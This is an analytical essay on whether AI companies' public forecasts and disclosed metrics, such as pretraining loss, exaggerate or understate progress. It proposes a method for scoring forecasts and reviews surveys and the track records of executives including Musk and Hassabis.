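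Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A perplexity of 2 means the model is, on average, as unsure of the next piece of text as if it were choosing between two equally likely options. Researchers often report the logarithm of this number, called loss. They measure it after pretraining, in which a model learns to predict enormous amounts of text, and before reinforcement learning, in which it learns to carry out tasks by trial and error.

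Pachocki proposed that companies adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. A company would promise not to cross each limit until it was good enough at understanding and monitoring its models. OpenAI's best public model, GPT-6.2 Astra, had a loss of 0.761, and an unreleased one had reached 0.732. Kaplan replied that Anthropic's Fable 5.2 had a loss of 0.237 and its best internal model had a loss of 0.225. The companies measured loss on different text, so these numbers don't mean that Anthropic is ahead.

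Loss is also a poor measure of how useful a finished model is. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that loss barely changed at OpenAI in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, because nearly all the progress came from later stages of training. Kaplan made the same objection by comparing two OpenAI models. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 (0.876 against 0.902) but scored 137 on Anthropic's capability index, while o3 scored 149. A limit set between those two losses would have blocked GPT-4.5, the weaker model, and allowed o3.

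Kaplan's objection about gaming the measure applies most directly to underhype. A company near a capability limit would benefit from reporting a worse loss, and it could do so easily, for example by changing the last part of pretraining in a way that later training makes up for. Customers wouldn't care, because they don't pay for loss. Making a model look worse on a broad set of practical tests is harder, because the company would have to sell a worse product or lie to its auditors. The choice of measure matters a great deal because any limit on capability will give companies a new reason to understate what their models can do.

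A falling loss curve is also good publicity, so both companies had something to gain from disclosing their figures. But OpenAI's disclosure also put pressure on Anthropic. Kokotajlo thanked OpenAI for publishing "more than Anthropic did", Mowshowitz called on Anthropic to follow, and Anthropic did so within two weeks. It had already released other figures in September, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which covers how much of Anthropic's AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee its agents and how it divides its computing power.

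Outsiders can't yet check most of these numbers. Both companies have promised to let independent evaluators work inside them, and Anthropic says its evaluators will have access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. The evaluators could test unreleased models directly and compare the results with what executives were telling interviewers that month. How much the public learns will depend on what the companies allow the evaluators to publish.

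## Scored forecasts: whether the errors lean one way

Most forecasts by AI companies should come true late or never if the companies habitually exaggerate, and events should outpace the forecasts if they habitually hold back. We can't judge which is happening from Amodei's forecast about code and Altman's about agents, because two forecasts are too few and people remember both for their boldness. A test needs many forecasts, and the result depends heavily on how they were chosen.

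### Why famous misses can't settle the question

When an executive says next year's model will be somewhat better than this year's, the prediction gets no headline and nobody checks it later. Executives who avoid dates may have no failures on record at all. The misses people remember therefore come mostly from speakers who were both bold and specific.

Some lists leave out successes on purpose. Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines* documents 44 failed predictions made by 30 people between 1950 and 2025. AGIRecord archives failed forecasts of AGI. Gizmodo's *Elon Musk's Worst Predictions and Broken Promises* collects Musk's failures, though it notes that some of his ideas have worked out. These lists are useful for checking exactly what someone said, but they can't give a failure rate because they don't count successes.

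Even a list that includes successes can be lopsided, because most forecasts say that something will happen *by* a date. Such a forecast fails if the event comes late but counts as a hit if it comes years early, even though the forecaster badly underestimated the pace. In 2025, according to the collection by jessicata, OpenAI wrote that it expected AI to be capable of "very small discoveries" in 2026 and was "pretty confident" of more significant ones in 2028 and beyond. But an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture in May 2026, more than a year and a half before 2028, and the Navier–Stokes proof followed in September. Judged by the outcome, OpenAI's forecast was underhype, but a grader counting hits and misses would mark the 2026 part correct.

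### A fairer procedure

In a fairer test, researchers would choose a fixed set of speakers, such as the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft AI and xAI, before looking at what anyone had predicted. They would then use full transcripts, posts and earnings calls to collect every prediction those people made in a given year that included a date, even the dull ones. A prediction that someone repeats in ten interviews should count once, unless the predicted date changes.

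The researchers would next write a rule for judging each claim true or false before looking up the outcome, preferably without knowing who made the claim. Otherwise a grader who dislikes Musk can read "smarter than any human" strictly and interpret a favourite speaker's claims generously. The researchers should also publish the share of claims that were too vague to score.

The last step is to record the direction and size of each error. The researchers can divide the actual wait by the predicted wait for a date, and the forecast by the outcome for a quantity. Either way, a ratio above 1 means the speaker promised too much. Amodei allowed six months at most for AI to write 90 percent of the code, and Anthropic probably took at least 14 months, which gives a ratio of about 2.3 or more.

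Averaging these ratios directly would mislead. If one forecast is double the outcome and another is half of it, the ratios are 2 and 0.5. Their average is 1.25, which suggests a lean towards hype that isn't there. Taking logarithms first makes the two errors cancel:

(log₂ 2 + log₂ 0.5) ÷ 2 = (1 − 1) ÷ 2 = 0

When a deadline has passed without the event, the ratio is only a minimum and keeps rising, so leaving such forecasts out would make the most over-optimistic speakers look more accurate than they are. Scoring forecasts before their deadlines makes all speakers look too accurate, because a forecast that something will happen "by" a date can only be proved right before then.

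One of jessicata's readers suggested building software to gather the predictions of about a hundred prominent AI commentators and report how often each was too fast or too slow. The best existing collections fall well short of this, and most of the people in them don't run AI companies.

### The survey of 421 forecasters

Epoch AI reviewed a survey by the AI Digest, a website about AI progress, that asked people to forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. The 421 participants came mostly through X and the site's newsletter. Nearly three-quarters said they had some experience in AI, usually five years or less, and as a group they were not company executives. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, so the group might have been expected to overestimate a year's progress.

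| Question about the end of 2025 | Starting level | Median forecast | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, AI research tasks (human baseline = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | Slight |
| SWE-Bench Verified, fixing software faults | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | Too high |
| Cybench, hacking contests | 35% | 62% | 82% | Too low |
| OSWorld, simple computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | Too low |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | Slight |
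| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | Too low |
| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% | Too high |

The group forecast benchmarks well, and its larger errors on them were more often too low than too high. Some participants guessed too low on Cybench partly because they had, in effect, predicted underhype. They expected companies to avoid publishing high hacking scores because these would attract scrutiny.

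Participants also estimated the probability that OpenAI would raise its own risk ratings for its models. The median forecasts were 60 percent for hacking, 65 percent for autonomy and 30 percent for biological and similar weapons. OpenAI raised all three. If the forecasts were well calibrated, one or two increases would have been most likely, but three questions are too few to show that the errors lean one way.

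Whether forecasts err high or low can depend on the week they are made. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, and the best score on FrontierMath jumped from 2 to about 25 percent. The median forecast was around 30 percent below the eventual result before the announcement and around 10 percent above it afterwards. A company's announcement can therefore shift outsiders' forecasts from too cautious to slightly too optimistic, even if every number in the announcement is accurate.

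Some participants also gave ranges that they thought had an 80 percent chance of containing the answer. For the five benchmarks, between 70 and 87 percent of the ranges contained it, which is decent calibration, but for revenue only 58 percent did. Participants who expected human-level machines by 2030 scored about as well on these one-year forecasts as those who expected them later.

These participants did far better than forecasters had a few years earlier. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a 2021 forecasting contest on MATH, a set of problems from school mathematics competitions. Forecasters expected the best model to score 12.7 percent by June 2022, and many thought a score above 20 percent extremely unlikely. Google's Minerva scored about 50 percent that month. AI specialists had expected even less progress than the forecasters. In another survey in mid-2022, a few months before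 ChatGPT appeared, researchers thought it would take years for AI to write a high school history essay.

### The State of AI Report's own record

The annual State of AI Report ends with about ten predictions for the next 12 months. Its authors, who aren't executives of AI laboratories either, grade them a year later. Of 69 predictions made from 2018 to 2025, they counted 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses, a hit rate of 48 percent, or 57 percent with half credit for partial hits. They deliberately choose unlikely events, such as the collapse of a particular takeover, so they don't regard 50 percent as the natural standard. Someone who predicted that nothing unusual would happen could score much higher without telling readers anything useful.

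They graded their own predictions, which leaves some room for generosity. For example, they predicted that a major conference or workshop would accept a paper generated by an "AI Scientist". A system built by the company Sakana AI wrote a paper that passed a workshop's review threshold, but Sakana then withdrew it under a prior agreement. They counted this as a hit, though a stricter grader might have called it partial. They publish a reason for every verdict, so readers can disagree.

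The authors say their misses are more about timing than direction. In 2023, for example, they predicted that somebody would spend more than $1 billion training a single model within a year, which was too early but came true soon afterwards. This looks like a mild lean towards hype, partly produced by the format. A prediction that something will happen within 12 months can only miss by being too early, because the authors would have counted a hit even if the event had come in the first week.

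### What company leaders predicted

The LessWrong collection by jessicata is the only one of the three with many statements by company leaders. It contains 11 graded predictions about 2025. Sorting them by direction gives eight that expected too much of AI, one that expected too little, one that was partly right and one that was correct. If errors in both directions were equally likely, a split of eight to one or worse in favour of overestimates would happen only about 2 percent of the time:

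(9 + 1) ÷ 2⁹ ≈ 0.02

That calculation assumes a random sample, which this is not. jessicata acknowledges that people who expect AI to be impressive are more likely to make striking near-term predictions. Only two of the 11 predictions came from heads of frontier developers, Musk and Amodei, and both were too bold. One of the others gave a 60 percent chance that an OpenAI model would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025, and it was wrong by about eight months.

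The collection also lists company leaders' predictions about 2026, and most of their deadlines are close. Mustafa Suleyman said that by the end of the year AI would act over "infinitely long time horizons", which nobody could ever observe. Zuckerberg guessed that within 12 to 18 months AI would write most of the code for some of Meta's AI projects, and only Meta has the records to check that. Emad Mostaque, who founded the image-generation company Stability AI, said that by 2026 an AI would probably do any job on the other side of a screen "better, faster, and cheaper". That was hype, since the best model fails more than half of the Remote Labor Index.

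Eric Schmidt, Google's former CEO, did better. He thought it likely that world-class AI mathematicians would emerge within a year, which was roughly right. Anthropic's forecast of AI that matches Nobel Prize winners "across most disciplines" by late 2026 or early 2027 is still open. One reader pointed out that this forecast is easy to misread, because it describes systems that could match a prizewinner on tasks that take hours, days or weeks, whereas prizewinning discoveries usually take years.

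### Musk and Hassabis

Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis have both put dates on human-level AI for years, and their records look very different.

| Speaker | When | Claim | Implied date | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musk | 2020 | AI "vastly smarter than humans" in under five years | 2025 | Missed |
| Musk | March 2024 | "Smarter than any single human next year" | End of 2025 | Missed |
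| Musk | April 2024 | "Probably next year, within two years" | End of 2025 to April 2026 | Missed |
| Musk | 2025 | Superintelligence that year, or "next year for sure" | End of 2026 | Almost certain to miss |
| Musk | January 2026 | Smarter than any human that year, or the next at the latest | End of 2026 or 2027 | Open |
| Hassabis | 2023 | AGI in five to ten years | 2028 to 2033 | Open |
| Hassabis | 2025 | AGI "probably like 3-5 years away" | 2028 to 2030 | Open |

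FOX 35 Orlando's *Elon Musk predicts AI will likely be smarter than 'all humans combined'* quotes the March 2024 post. Morris (2024) covered the April interview in *Elon Musk predicts AI will be smarter than humans by next year* and gave the forecast as the end of 2025. Tangermann quoted the looser wording about two years in *Smarter Than Elon*. The 2023 statement by Hassabis is the least reliable entry because it comes from an anonymous website, inhumain's *AI Prediction Scorecard*. A grader could dispute the verdicts on Musk, because models at the end of 2025 beat most people at mathematics but failed at simple office work. jessicata called the March 2024 claim "mostly false" for that reason.

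The strongest point against Musk is that his date keeps moving. In March 2024 he put the event about 21 months away. Twenty-two months later, in Davos, he put it between 11 and 23 months away. Over the same period, his larger claim, that AI would surpass all humans combined, moved from 2029 to 2030 or 2031. His forecast for self-driving taxis slipped in much the same way. In 2019 he was "very confident" that Tesla would have them the following year. This slippage is a good reason to discount his next date before it arrives.

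Hassabis has kept the same forecast dates for AGI as they have drawn nearer, as he should if he believes them. A table in *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* lists his view as about a 50 percent chance by 2030, which is consistent with those dates. He has been more consistent than Musk, but none of these forecasts has come due, so we can't yet tell whether he is more accurate. His test for AGI is also harder than most. He wants a system that can invent its own scientific hypotheses and "come up with a new Riemann hypothesis", so November's proof of the existing one doesn't meet his test. He is less cautious about medicine, and has said that AI might help cure all disease within the next decade or so.

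### Insiders and outsiders

Surveys can show whether people inside a company expect more from AI than people outside it, but not yet who is right. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compared Anthropic's staff with American adults. Of the staff who responded, 91 percent said AI would be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39 percent of the public. More than half of the staff thought AI would be able to do at least 80 percent of their current work by then, but only 5 percent of American workers thought the same about their own jobs.

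The public and Anthropic's employees largely agreed on what AI could already do. *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a detailed Korean summary, describes the methods. In August 2026, the polling company Morning Consult surveyed 10,980 adults from an opt-in online panel, and Anthropic surveyed 1,334 employees from every department. These employees were not mainly executives, and their answers weren't company forecasts. The public could answer "don't know", and the researchers excluded those answers. Employees could only skip a question.

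Anthropic's staff didn't rate present AI more highly than the public did, so their optimism may not come mainly from seeing secret models. The gap seems to be more about how fast each group expects AI to improve. Sacher and colleagues point to experience as an explanation. Of the people who use AI at work, 59 percent of Anthropic's staff said it cut a task to a quarter of the time or less, compared with 26 percent of the public. Two other explanations are at least as plausible. People who expect rapid progress are more likely to apply for a job at Anthropic, and staff who own its shares have a reason to hope for rapid progress.

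The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) asked about a far more demanding milestone than a single discovery. It counted as AGI an AI on public sale that outperforms 90 percent of the professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of their useful tasks, and costs no more than five times as much as they do. The panel included AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and some industry leaders, along with superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests. In April and May 2026, the median expert's date for AGI was 2050 and the median superforecaster's was 2047. Although these dates seem to reveal an even wider gap, someone could consistently expect a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 and AGI of this kind in 2050.

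The year 2050 also assumes that AGI arrives this century, which the median expert thought 80 percent likely. Combining the two medians gives an overall chance by 2050 of roughly

0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4

so the experts were somewhat more sceptical than the headline date suggests. Industry leaders were much more optimistic than the other experts when the panel began, according to a summary of its first results by the Forecasting Research Institute. This is the comparison closest to the question of executives' bias, but it will take years to resolve.

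The panel's one quick test counted against the cautious side. Respondents predicted the length of software task that AI would be able to complete 80 percent of the time by the end of 2026, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The starting point was 1.5 hours. Experts predicted 3.4 hours, superforecasters 3.5 and the public 3. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview.

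### What the mathematics results changed

In 2025 the same institute's experts estimated the chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that a quarter of them put it at 81 percent and another quarter at 30 percent. OpenAI's agents solved one more than 13 years before that deadline. Forecasters who trusted their own record had to decide how much such a surprise should change their other views.

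The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel changed his forecast a great deal. In July 2025, on the Limitless Podcast, he gave AGI a 60 percent chance of arriving by 2040. Early in 2026 he would still have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. In November he wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) that AI was at most a couple of years from matching the best human AI researchers and would match the best experts in every field by 2030.

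Patel argues that AI solves well-defined mathematical problems through persistence and by connecting ideas from distant fields. Much AI research depends on the same abilities, since laboratories care more about whether a new method trains a better model than about the theory behind it. Once AI can do that research, he argues, progress should speed up everywhere else. The philosopher Toby Ord has objected that there is very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or open up new fields of mathematics. Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without those abilities.

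That is a good reply about mathematics, but it is less convincing when extended to AI research. A computer can check a proof easily, while testing a training method may take a large and expensive experiment. Patel also relies on evidence besides mathematics, including METR's study of Anthropic and the company's own statement that Claude led more than 26 percent of its AI research work in August, up from under 1 percent in February. His forecast therefore depends partly on figures that companies chose to publish.

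Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, says the METR study prompted many people to reconsider their dates, so mathematics wasn't the only cause. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, found little reason to change its dates mid-year, according to its *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), but issued new ones in November. The blog Planned Obsolescence graded its January forecasts five months early in *Hurtling through 2026* (2026). Its forecast for the length of software tasks already looked too conservative by March. Its prediction that AI wouldn't get a paper into a top mathematics journal had also failed, though less clearly than the author first thought.

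Others who knew about the same theorems moved less. On 27 November, Patel published a debate titled *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. In it, Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, gave about a 20 percent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation was 2040, which is compatible with the 30 percent chance he gave in 2025 that AI would fully automate remote work within ten years. Daniel Kokotajlo put the chance of an intelligence explosion producing such AI before 2029 above 50 percent and expected superintelligence in 2027. A year earlier, he had expected strong AGI in five to ten years and described himself as less bullish than the companies.

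### Errors about capability and errors about adoption

Many of these disagreements are smaller once we separate what AI can do from how much people use it. A reader told Patel that AI wasn't changing real jobs in the way his essay implied. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) agreed that current systems can't automate white-collar work, because they don't learn on the job as people do. He still expects superintelligence by 2030, because he thinks AI research can be automated first.

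The State of AI Report's predictions from 2018 to 2024 scored 75 percent on industry and 63 percent on research, but only 38 percent on investment and 38 percent on geopolitics, with half credit for partial hits. Investment and geopolitics had just four predictions each, so one different result could change either score by up to 25 percentage points.

Revenue is usually the easiest part of adoption to measure, and forecasters have both underestimated and overestimated it. The AI Digest's participants expected about half the revenue that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI reached. This was partly because they started from an outdated figure, but many also assumed revenue would double or triple in a year, and it grew about 4.8-fold. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who forecast AGI by 2027 in a widely read series of essays, overestimated revenue. *How did Leo do* found AI's capabilities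 roughly on his predicted path but called revenue his clearest miss. He had forecast a rate of $100 billion a year by mid-2026, and the best figure at the time of grading was $60 billion. A reader objected that the forecast was off by less than a factor of two, with months still to go.

Revenue also measures only one kind of adoption. A few companies that spend heavily on coding agents can multiply an AI developer's sales while most offices change little, and McKinsey's survey suggests that something like this happened in 2026. One executive could therefore have correctly predicted rapid sales growth that year while another wrongly predicted a transformed economy, even if both had the same model in mind.
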